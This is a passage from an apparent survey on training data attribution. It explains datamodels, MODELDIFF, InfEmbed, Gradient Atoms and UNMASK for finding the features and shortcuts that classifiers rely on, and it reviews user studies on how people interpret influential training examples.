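The last two vectors point in opposite directions, and both are at right angles to the first. A program that groups test fish by the angles between their vectors would therefore separate the three kinds of fish, while the list for the ordinary fish alone did not show that stripes and reefs could occur separately. But in the model that relies mainly on the reef, whose fifth training point is a plain fish on a reef, only the signs of the two entries of 2/3 change. The angles stay the same, so the program would produce the same groups for both models, and somebody would still have to find out which feature each model uses.

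### Datamodels

Ilyas and colleagues obtain the vectors from a very large experiment. They train many classifiers, each on a random subset of the training data, and record the result for every test photograph. The result they use is the margin, which is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. A negative margin means that the network gets the photograph wrong. For each test photograph, they then fit a linear model that predicts the margin from the list of training photographs in the subset:

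$$\text{predicted margin} = w_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,b_i$$

Here $b_i$ is 1 if the subset contains training photograph $i$ and 0 if it does not. The weight $w_i$ estimates how much including that photograph raises the margin. If $f_k$ is the margin of the $k$-th of $m$ classifiers and $b_{ki}$ records whether its subset contained photograph $i$, the weights minimise

$$\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\Big(f_k - w_0 - \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,b_{ki}\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|$$

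The penalty, whose strength is $\lambda$, sets many weights to exactly zero. This reflects the expectation that a prediction depends on only some of the training photographs, and it keeps the linear model from fitting random differences between training runs. A linear model fit to 300,000 classifiers without the penalty made worse predictions than one fit to 10,000 with it.

For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 classifiers on random halves of the data. A machine with eight fast processors can train about 40,000 of them a day, so training them all takes a little over a week. The same classifiers can be used for every test photograph, so new photographs require no further training. Few people could repeat this with a large network. Park and colleagues report that TRAK, which needs only a handful of trained networks, can match datamodels at predicting the outcome of training on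 random subsets and is 100 to 1,000 times faster. Small networks may also be able to stand in for large ones, since *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports that data influences models consistently across scale.

The weights predict the effects of removing data well. Ilyas and colleagues removed between 10 and 1,280 training images, chosen in several ways, and retrained. The predicted and actual changes in margin had a correlation of 0.96. Removing images with a weight of zero made almost no difference, which is reassuring because comparing whole vectors relies on small entries as well as large ones.

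The size of the random subsets affects which images get large weights. For a photograph of a plane against a blue sky, if each subset contains most of the training data, many similar planes always remain, so the margin hardly changes and no single plane gets much weight. If each subset contains a tenth of the data, nearly all the similar planes are sometimes missing, and the linear model divides the resulting drop in margin among those planes. Small subsets therefore reduce the problem that leave-one-out influence has with common features, but they are worse at isolating the two or three images that an unusual prediction depends on. When Ilyas and colleagues switched from half of the data to a tenth, the top-ranked training images changed noticeably for some test images.

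A datamodel also describes a training procedure rather than a particular classifier. Its weights are averages over thousands of networks with different random starting points, so they may not reflect a feature that one network learned but most of the others did not.

### Groups of images that depend on the same data

Ilyas and colleagues used the vectors to look for structure in CIFAR-10 in two ways, starting with clustering. They computed the similarity between every pair of vectors within a class, then used a standard algorithm to divide the images into groups with similar vectors. Each group they displayed seemed to contain a recognisable kind of image with distinctive visual features. They displayed only the tightest groups, so the rest may be harder to describe.

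Ilyas and colleagues also applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Each direction is a weighted combination of training images. Sorting the test images along one direction puts those that depend most positively on the combination at one end and those that depend most negatively on it at the other. The images at one end typically shared a visible property, such as a pose together with a colour scheme. Those at the other end had either the same property but a different label, or the same label without the property. They interpret such a direction as a trade-off, in which some training images help one group of test images and harm the other.

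Retraining supported this interpretation. The researchers chose three directions at random from the top 50, removed the training images with the largest positive weights in each, and retrained the networks. The average margin fell for the 100 test images at the positive end and rose for the 100 at the negative end, with almost no change over the whole test set. The groups therefore reflect how the networks use their training data. But removing images of dogs in a certain pose also removes whatever colours and backgrounds come with the pose, so the experiment doesn't confirm the name a person gives the group.

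There are also many directions to name. In the datamodel vectors, 500 directions account for only half of the variation between images, whereas ten account for at least 90% in a standard network's internal representation.

### Comparing two ways of training

A person faced with hundreds of directions needs some reason to look at one before another. Shah, Park and colleagues (2022), in *MODELDIFF*, look for directions that matter under one way of training and not under another. The two ways might differ in whether the network has already learned from other photographs, for example. Both use the same training set, so their datamodel vectors have matching entries. The method has six steps:

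1. Compute a datamodel vector for every test image under each way of training, and scale each vector to length 1.
2. For each test image, subtract from the first vector the part that points in the same direction as the second.
3. Find the principal components of what remains.
4. For each component, look at the test images whose remainders align with it most closely.
5. Guess which feature these images share.
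6. Add that feature to other test images and measure how the predictions change under each way of training.

If $u$ and $v$ are the scaled vectors of one test image under the first and second ways of training, the remainder in the second step is $u - (u^\top v)\,v$. Suppose there are only two training images, a spider on a leaf and a spider on a web, and a test spider has $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $v = (1, 0)$. The remainder is $(0.6, 0.8) - 0.6\,(1, 0) = (0, 0.8)$, and its only nonzero entry is for the spider on the web.

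Before anyone looks at images, a calculation can check that a component separates the two ways of training. Let $\Theta_1$ and $\Theta_2$ be the tables of vectors, with one row per test image, and let $c$ be the component. Shah and colleagues prove that if datamodels were exact, the difference

$$\|\Theta_1 c\|^2 - \|\Theta_2 c\|^2$$

would equal the difference in how strongly the two kinds of network respond when training images become more or less common in proportion to their weights in $c$. A large positive value means that this combination of training images matters much more under the first way of training.

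Shah and colleagues made one of their comparisons using Living17, a set of photographs of 17 kinds of animal. They trained half of the networks with data augmentation, which randomly crops and mirrors the photographs during training, and half without it. Augmentation raised accuracy from about 81% to 89%. One component picked out test photographs of spiders that all had a web in the background, unlike photographs of spiders chosen at random. They guessed that augmentation makes networks rely more on webs, so they overlaid a web pattern on the test photographs at 30% opacity. The probability of "spider", averaged over all the photographs and 500 networks of each kind, rose by 11% with augmentation and by 1% without.

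The table gives the results from the paper's main text for all three comparisons.

| What differed in training | Feature added | Label | Larger effect | Other networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data augmentation | Spider web | Spider | +11% (with) | +1% |
| Data augmentation | Yellow polka dots | Salamander | +14% (with) | +2% |
| Earlier training on ImageNet | Yellow patch | Landbird | +12% (without) | Decrease |
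| Earlier training on ImageNet | Human face in the background | Landbird | Up to +4% (with) | No significant change |
| Step size and batch size | Black-and-white patch | Dog | +14% (small steps, large batches) | +9% |
| Step size and batch size | Two high-contrast rectangles | Truck | +7% (small steps, large batches) | +2% |

The introduction and captions give somewhat different figures, such as 15% and 13% for the spider web, apparently measured at other intensities. The gap between the two kinds of network widened as the added feature became stronger.

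The bird networks had to distinguish land birds from water birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. Earlier training on ImageNet removed their reliance on yellow but introduced a smaller reliance on faces, presumably because many of the land birds had people in their backgrounds and the ImageNet networks could already represent faces. The networks without earlier training were only about 64% accurate, so they may have relied on yellow partly because they had learned little else.

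The vectors revealed differences between the networks that their predictions did not show. Shah and colleagues repeated the analysis using only test images that both kinds of network usually classified the same way. Five of the six components hardly changed, with cosines of at least 0.977 to the originals. The component for faces changed more, with a cosine of 0.74, but still led to images with faces.

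### Testing the guess on other images

Most of the published cases discussed earlier stopped at the equivalent of the fifth step, after somebody had noticed a feature in a group of images. The sixth step uses that observation to make a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. If the augmented networks had responded to the spiders' legs or to the blurred leaves behind them, adding a web to a photograph of a bear would have changed the probability of "spider" very little. A strange pattern might push any classifier towards "spider", but the networks without augmentation, which serve as a control, barely reacted to the same pictures.

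Editing an image tests only the pattern that was added, which may differ from the feature the researchers had in mind. For dogs, the guess was that networks trained with small steps and large batches rely more on black-and-white texture. But the patch that Shah and colleagues added "loosely resembles a black-white dog nose", according to the paper's appendix, so a network that recognises noses and ignores texture could also respond to it. Adding a checkerboard in the same colours would separate the two explanations. Similarly, adding a fishing net would show whether the networks trained with data augmentation respond to spider webs or to any mesh of thin lines.

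Edited photographs are often unnatural. No real photograph has a web stretched across the whole frame at 30% opacity, and a network's reaction to such a picture may be poor evidence of how it uses a real web behind a real spider. In their definition of a useful edit, Shah and colleagues address part of this problem by requiring the added feature to occur naturally in the data and to mean something to a person. Without these requirements, an invisible alteration designed to fool one of the networks could distinguish the two kinds of network, as could a bizarre picture unlike anything in the data. Whether an edit meets the requirements is a matter of judgement.

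Adding a feature also doesn't show whether the classifier needs it. Adding a web to photographs of other animals raises the probability of "spider", but the networks may recognise spiders just as well without webs, as the tench classifier recognised fish without hands in the picture. Painting out the webs behind spiders would test this. Some features, such as an animal's pose or age, are hard to add or remove.

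The guess in the fifth step is the weakest part of the method. Researchers can only test features they think of, and a group of images with no obvious common property gives them nothing to test. The dog images were hard to interpret because CIFAR-10 has low resolution, so Shah and colleagues went back to the training images. They looked for those that influenced the group much more under one way of training than the other, and found black-and-white objects from other classes. This is the old practice of reading influential examples, but they chose the examples by combining scores across the whole group and comparing two kinds of network.

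A program can also guess the shared feature. CLIP, a network that represents pictures and words in the same space, can find the words that fit a group of images better than they fit the rest of the data. Shah and colleagues gave it about 20,000 common English words. It proposed "yellow", "canary" and "lemon" for one group of birds and "florists", "florist" and "faces" for the other. Choosing "florist" or "faces" from the second list would have led to quite different edits. Adding flowers to the photographs would have tested "florist", and could have failed even though the images did share a feature. CLIP is also limited to features that have names and that it can recognise.

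All six guesses in the table held up, but the method produces many more than six directions, so this doesn't show how often such guesses are right. The method misses any feature that networks trained in the two ways use equally, because the subtraction removes it. It also takes a lot of computation. Shah and colleagues trained 50,000 to 120,000 networks for each way of training, though they found that a tenth as many gave similar vectors for the bird networks, with an average cosine above 0.9.

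### Errors with the same cause

Anyone with a single trained classifier and a list of its mistakes needs a method that takes less computation. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) introduce one, InfEmbed, in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*. It groups test points by their influence scores in one network to find errors that are "wrong for the same reason". The paper defines the reason for a prediction as the vector of every training example's influence score on that prediction.

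InfEmbed avoids computing these long vectors by working with the gradients multiplied by $H^{-1/2}$, whose dot products are the influence scores. A low-rank approximation of the Hessian shortens each of these products to 100 numbers. Test points with nearby short vectors have similar influence scores with every training point, because the scores are dot products. InfEmbed then groups the short vectors with K-means, a standard algorithm that repeatedly assigns each vector to the nearest of $K$ group centres and moves the centres until the groups stop changing. For each group with low accuracy, the user looks at its opponents, the training points that most increase the group's total loss.

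Two test points can have similar vectors without sharing features. Wang and colleagues show that the similarity depends on the network's errors as well as its representations, as it does with the gradient cosine. Two photographs therefore tend to land in the same group if they have the same true label and the same wrong prediction. Wang and colleagues present this as an advantage, because an older method needed a hand-tuned setting to get groups with uniform labels. But it also makes a group's low accuracy less informative. On a collection of news articles in four categories, a classifier made 475 errors among 7,600 articles, and InfEmbed found nine groups containing 452 articles with an accuracy of 3%. Sorting the errors into a table by true and predicted category would give 12 cells, each with an accuracy of zero, without any influence scores.

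The method also works only for wrong or uncertain predictions, because a confidently correct prediction has a gradient close to zero whichever feature the network used. Datamodels avoid this problem because they predict a margin, which does not shrink to zero when the network is confident.

Benchmarks with known causes of error provide a fairer test. One, dcbench, contains 1,235 models with deliberately planted faults, including false correlations between a feature and a class. The score is the share of the top ten examples in a reported group that belong to the true group. On the models with false correlations, InfEmbed scored 0.55 for natural images, 0.62 for medical images and 0.65 for medical recordings. Domino, the best earlier method, scored 0.45, 0.60 and 0.55. On SpotCheck, a benchmark of synthetic images, InfEmbed found 91% of the planted weaknesses and the best competitor found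 85%. But 15% of the weaknesses InfEmbed reported were false, compared with 7% for the competitor.

On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the groups give more specific clues than a list of errors does. Wang and colleagues searched 5,000 test photographs for groups of at least 25 with an accuracy of 40% or less, and found 25 such groups. One group mixed two unrelated classes, vine snakes and analogue clocks. Its four strongest opponents came from a variety of classes, and all showed a clock hand. They concluded that the network treats clock hands and snakes as similar. The shared feature could be described equally well as a thin dark line on a plain background, and four photographs are too few to tell which description is right. Still, few people would have thought of comparing snakes with clocks, and the guess is easy to test by erasing the clock hands.

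Wang and colleagues planted a shortcut in hand radiographs by adding a tag, stripes or blur to every training image from the middle of puberty. They left the test images unchanged. In earlier work by Adebayo and colleagues, class agreement gave no warning in this situation, but InfEmbed did. For each of the three shortcuts, the worst group consisted of test images from the affected class, and about 80% of the group's opponents were training images with the shortcut.

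Every training image of that class had the shortcut, so the 80% could just reflect the class. But opponents are harmful, and training images normally help test images of their own class. The tagged radiographs probably do harm by teaching the network to rely on the tag instead of the bones, as the faintly striped fish on a strong reef did in the earlier calculation. A list full of harmful examples from the correct class is therefore a warning sign even for a reader who has not noticed the tag. The experiment lacks a control network trained on clean radiographs, where opponents should come mostly from other classes.

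Once such training images are known, removing some of them may help. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (2024) uses datamodels to find and remove a small number of training examples that disproportionately affect accuracy on groups where the classifier does badly.

Users of InfEmbed have to name the feature themselves, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The test set also has to contain the kind of error the user hopes to find. If a hospital's test images all carried the same tag as its training images, the hospital would see high accuracy and no suspicious group.

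### Shared directions among the training points

InfEmbed starts from mistakes, and ModelDiff starts from a difference between two ways of training. *Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) finds candidate features without any test points. It collects the loss gradients of all the training texts, adjusts them for curvature and approximates each one as a combination of a few shared directions. Texts that push the model's parameters the same way share a direction.

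Rosser applied it to a language model trained on 5,000 instructions with answers and asked for 500 directions. The 20 texts most strongly associated with a direction had raw gradients with an average cosine above 0.1 for only 43 of the 500. Rosser regards most of the others as noise or overly broad mixtures. The clearest directions corresponded to kinds of task, such as short factual questions, grammar correction and simple arithmetic, rather than to topics like history or science.

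The final check changes the model's parameters instead of its input. Moving them along the direction for bulleted lists raised the share of answers with bulleted lists from 33% to 94%, and moving them the other way lowered it to zero. The texts behind another direction suggested that it made the model ask for missing input. Moving the parameters one way stopped this behaviour, but moving them the other way increased it by only five percentage points and made the answers longer. Rosser suggests that this direction may actually separate terse answers from wordy ones, which could not have been learned from the texts alone.

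### A search that uses no influence scores

Editing inputs can test a guess about what a classifier has learned even if the guess didn't come from influence scores. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) presents a method for text classifiers that finds candidate features without such scores. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a small program that returns true or false for any text. One pattern might be that the second sentence contains "never". The method keeps the patterns that statistical tests show are associated with a label in two separate parts of the training data. For each remaining pattern, a language model rewrites texts to remove it without changing the correct label. The program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. If the classifier's probability for the associated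 label then falls clearly, the classifier relied on the pattern.

Ravuru and Srivastava tested ten patterns from a large collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference, including word overlap and negation. The edits confirmed that a classifier based on BERT relied on nine of them, and that one based on RoBERTa, a similar language model trained more extensively, relied on six. One pattern combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. The odds of a contradiction were ten times as high with this pattern as without it, yet neither classifier relied on it. Someone who found this pattern in a list of influential examples would have had good reason to think, wrongly, that the classifiers used it.

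BERT and RoBERTa learned from the same data, so studying the data alone could not have revealed the difference between them. The search for candidates does not use the classifier, so everything specific to BERT or RoBERTa comes from their predictions, especially from the edits. Influence scores may still help to choose candidates that are more likely to matter to a given classifier. They also identify the training points behind a shortcut, which UNMASK does only indirectly, by listing the texts that contain a pattern.

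When a language model proposes the patterns, the method depends less on what a person happens to notice. In a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, six of the ten patterns involved words for groups of people, such as religions or ethnicities, and together they covered six of the eight groups that the data set's creators track. A simple count of the words most typical of each label found only insults. But a short program must be able to recognise each pattern, which largely excludes topic, style and tone, as well as almost everything in a photograph.

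The edits have weaknesses too. A rewrite that removes "never" may also change the rhythm or length of the sentence. When a text contained several patterns, Ravuru and Srivastava usually removed them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of each pattern. For the comments, all ten patterns passed when removed together, but one failed for BERT when removed alone. In an audit of 100 rewritten texts, 94 kept their correct label.

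None of the 13 patterns tested on film reviews, mostly words of approval or dislike, had a significant effect when removed. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this the right answer, because such words are what the task is about and do not count as shortcuts. But the classifier must respond to these words in some way, and a rewrite that keeps a positive review positive will probably replace one word of praise with another. When an edit has no significant effect, the classifier may ignore the feature, or the edit may have replaced it with something equivalent.

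## How people read influential examples

In most of these methods, the last step is for a person to look at some training examples and decide what they have in common. Researchers usually do this themselves, using examples from their own papers. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 other people to do it, as part of their study comparing models with and without planted shortcuts.

### Recommending a dog classifier

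About half the participants had trained a machine learning model before. They assessed classifiers of dog breeds, some normal and some that relied on a shortcut, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups and told only one group about potential shortcuts. Participants saw influential training images, heat maps, concept scores (which measure how much a prediction depends on a feature named in advance) or, as a control, only the model's predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

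| Shown to participants | Not told, normal model | Not told, shortcut model | Told, normal model | Told, shortcut model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

When participants saw influential examples, their median rating was 3 in all four conditions, so there is no sign that they could tell the good model from the bad one. Only concept scores led participants to reject the shortcut model, and only after the researchers had told them about possible shortcuts.

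Among participants who knew nothing about shortcuts, those in the control group saw only predictions and gave both models a median rating of 4. Those who saw influential examples gave both a median rating of 3, a statistically significant drop for each model. The examples made people more cautious, but about the normal model as much as the faulty one. If the study had included only the faulty model, the lower rating would have looked like evidence that the examples helped people detect the fault.

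Very different sets of ratings on a five-point scale can have the same median. For example, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3 and 3, 3, 3, 5, 5 both have a median of 3, although their averages are 2.2 and 3.8. A median can also move a whole point when one person changes their rating. Informed participants who saw only predictions gave the shortcut model a higher median than the normal one, which is hard to explain except by chance. The four identical medians therefore don't rule out that participants had a modest ability to tell the models apart.

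Whether people recommend a model is also an indirect measure of what they have noticed about it. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) reports that participants in its pilot studies judged a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. Someone in the dog study could likewise have spotted the shortcut and still recommended the model. Others may have rated the model lower because the examples looked odd, without having any particular feature in mind.

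### Judging a prediction

Training examples do better when people have to decide whether a prediction is right. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 lay participants photographs with the classifier's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. Some also saw a heat map, and others saw the three training photographs of the predicted class that were closest to the test photograph in the network's representation.

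On ImageNet photographs, participants were right 76.1% of the time with the training photographs, 72.6% with Grad-CAM heat maps and 72.4% with neither. Training photographs also did better in a small comparison among 11 experts, who were right 76.7% of the time with them and 68.0% with Grad-CAM. The training photographs were nearest neighbours and had not been ranked by influence.

In one case from the paper, the classifier had labelled a photograph of a bee-eater "lorikeet", and the three training photographs showed lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacks. A participant could see from these that the label was wrong, as they might have just as easily from a bird guide, without learning whether the classifier used colour, beak or background.

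The task may not require any information about the classifier. The researchers also tested heat maps from a separate program that marks the most conspicuous object in a photograph without using the classifier. Participants who saw these maps were right 72.1% of the time, about the same as with Grad-CAM.

Someone who knows which features a classifier uses should be able to predict its answers, including the wrong ones. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a test of this for heat maps, with 1,150 participants. They studied a few images with explanations, then predicted the classifier's output for new images. Participants predicted less accurately with uninformative explanations than with none. The same procedure would work for influential examples, with random training images of the same class as a control. If the result carried over, people shown a misleading list of examples would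 predict less accurately than people shown no list.

### What users say they want

User research on training data attribution has mostly asked people what they find helpful. *AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) sorts influential examples into four groups, according to whether an example supports or opposes the prediction and whether it belongs to the predicted class. The user sees supporting examples from both classes when the prediction is correct, and all four groups when it is wrong. Within each group, the method favours examples that resemble the test point but differ from one another.

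The researchers invited 33 unpaid volunteers, from master's students to professors, to rate the explanations. Among those with more machine learning experience, 88% agreed that the explanation of a wrong prediction helped them understand it, compared with 67% of those with less experience. All 33 thought the contrast between groups helped.

The volunteers rated only this method because the researchers feared that people comparing several would guess which answer was wanted. The ratings therefore can't show that four groups are better than one. A person can also find an explanation clear and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

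Nematov and colleagues could have run a stricter test using another experiment in the same paper. They had relabelled text messages according to simple rules, such as treating most French messages as spam, and confirmed that the classifier had learned the rules. Between 88% and 99% of the supporting examples that AIDE selected fitted the rule. Showing the volunteers these examples and asking them to name the rule would have measured whether readers reach the right conclusion.

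In *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) asked 31 developers to configure an imaginary debugging tool for a bird classifier and a credit-scoring model. The developers could choose to see one to ten training examples for each error. Nobody chose fewer than three, and 64% of the choices were for ten, the maximum, so some developers might have wanted more. The developers explained that a group of examples let them check their own ideas about the error.

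Those ideas differed, and the developers also wanted to know different things. Their choices were split fairly evenly between the effects of removing an example, relabelling it and giving it more weight. The researchers conclude that explanations should adapt to the user's hypothesis. That would make a tool more convenient, but it could also help users find support for a wrong hypothesis.

### Where readers go wrong

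People notice some features more easily than others, and the easiest to notice are not always those that matter most to the classifier. Sixt and colleagues tested this with computer-generated pictures of two imaginary animals that differ in the position of their legs. In the training pictures, the type of animal was also linked to its colour and to the shape of its blocks, but the researchers made the link with colour harder to see. The network relied more on colour than on shape. Changing only an animal's colour flipped 7.1% of the network's predictions, compared with 3.9% for changing only the shape of its blocks.

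In the main study, 71 participants looked at 50 pictures sorted by the network's answer and its confidence, then said whether each of five properties was relevant to the network. While 93% correctly said that shape was relevant, only 59% said that colour was, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. People reading influential examples have to do the same kind of noticing, although these pictures were not influential examples.

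The participants' written answers help explain the failures. Many expected a relevant feature to fit every picture, so they ruled out colour after finding blue animals of both types. Most who reasoned this way missed the colour bias. Someone reading a list of influential radiographs could make the same mistake by dismissing a hospital tag because two of the ten images lack it.

Naming the feature is itself difficult. Another group in the same study saw concepts that a program had discovered automatically and displayed as highlighted regions, and only 32% of their answers were correct, which is worse than guessing. Concept scores had given the best result in the dog study, but those concepts had names. Participants who saw only a highlighted animal could not tell whether its colour, shape or rotation mattered. People looking at influential photographs face the same problem, usually without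 highlighting.

Readers may also project their own beliefs onto the classifier. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) tries to reduce this problem by choosing examples for how well they teach, but better-chosen examples cannot help with a feature that people cannot see.

*This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) gives the clearest demonstration of such a feature. The researchers studied ProtoPNet, a network that classifies birds by comparing patches of a photograph with patches of training photographs, called prototypes. It can display the matching patches as its explanation. For 100 of the 200 bird species in their data, the researchers saved the training photographs with strong JPEG compression, which leaves traces that people barely notice.

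The networks learned to use the traces. Accuracy was 80% to 82% on test photographs compressed in the same way, but 45% to 50% on the originals. The photographs of the other 100 species were the same in both tests, so the whole drop came from the compressed half, where accuracy must have fallen by roughly 63 to 72 percentage points. Similarity to the prototypes also dropped sharply, although the compressed and original photographs looked the same to a person. Someone who saw two matching wings would have named the wing as the feature, and could not have learned about the compression from the display.

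In a second experiment, the researchers added invisible noise to photographs of birds. The network then matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach, but still classified the bird correctly.

Prototype networks differ from the classifiers in most work on influence because they use similarity scores to reach a decision. The gap between human and network similarity still matters for influence scores, since these also depend on the network's own representation. The compression experiment is more relevant here than the noise experiment, which required deliberate tampering. Photographs from different sources often differ in compression, and an influence ranking might well favour training photographs with the same compression traces as the test photograph, which a reader looking at the birds would not notice.

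Blur is easier to see than compression, but readers thinking about dogs could still overlook it. Adebayo and colleagues did not report separate ratings for each shortcut, so it is unknown how often this happens.

Readers who look only at the top few examples may find them too similar to show which feature the classifier has learned. Nematov and colleagues show a spam message whose four most influential training messages are nearly identical. Because the four share almost all their words, a reader can't tell which words mattered. A short list can mislead even when its examples vary, because they may share a feature by chance. If half of the training photographs in a class have a blue background, three picked at random will all have one 12.5% of the time, and at least seven out of ten will have one 17% of the time.

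A list of influential examples can also lead readers to trust a wrong prediction. When Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen repeated their study with dog breeds, including photographs altered to fool the classifier, showing participants training examples lowered their accuracy from 61.7% to 57.2%. For the altered photographs, the examples often showed a breed almost identical to the true one, and participants tended to accept the wrong label. Hanawa and colleagues treat resemblance as a minimum requirement for an explanation, but a convincing resemblance can make an error harder to spot.

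### What examples do well

Influential examples have one clear advantage over heat maps because they show what accompanied a feature in the training data. Nematov and colleagues investigated a photograph of a fish that their classifier had called a dog. People appeared in all the training photographs that supported the prediction and in all those that opposed it. People were not a common element of the fish photographs that, by contrast, supported "dog". The researchers guessed that the classifier associated people with dogs because more of its training photographs showed people with dogs than with fish.

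Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen observed that heat maps often mark the main object whether or not the prediction is right. The maps therefore give the reader little help in judging whether a prediction is right.

The researchers then looked for other misclassified fish and found more photographs with people in them. This supports the guess, but they would also need to know how many photographs of fish with people the classifier got right. Painting out the people and running the classifier again would be a more direct test. The examples were still useful because they suggested a specific hypothesis that anyone could understand and check.

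Examples chosen without influence scores can also help people find features. In the study by Sixt and colleagues, people who saw a grid of pictures sorted by the classifier's output answered correctly 81% of the time. People who saw altered versions of each picture, generated to show what would change the classifier's answer, were correct 85% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant. The grid requires only the classifier's outputs, so it is a demanding baseline for any claim that influence rankings help people find features.
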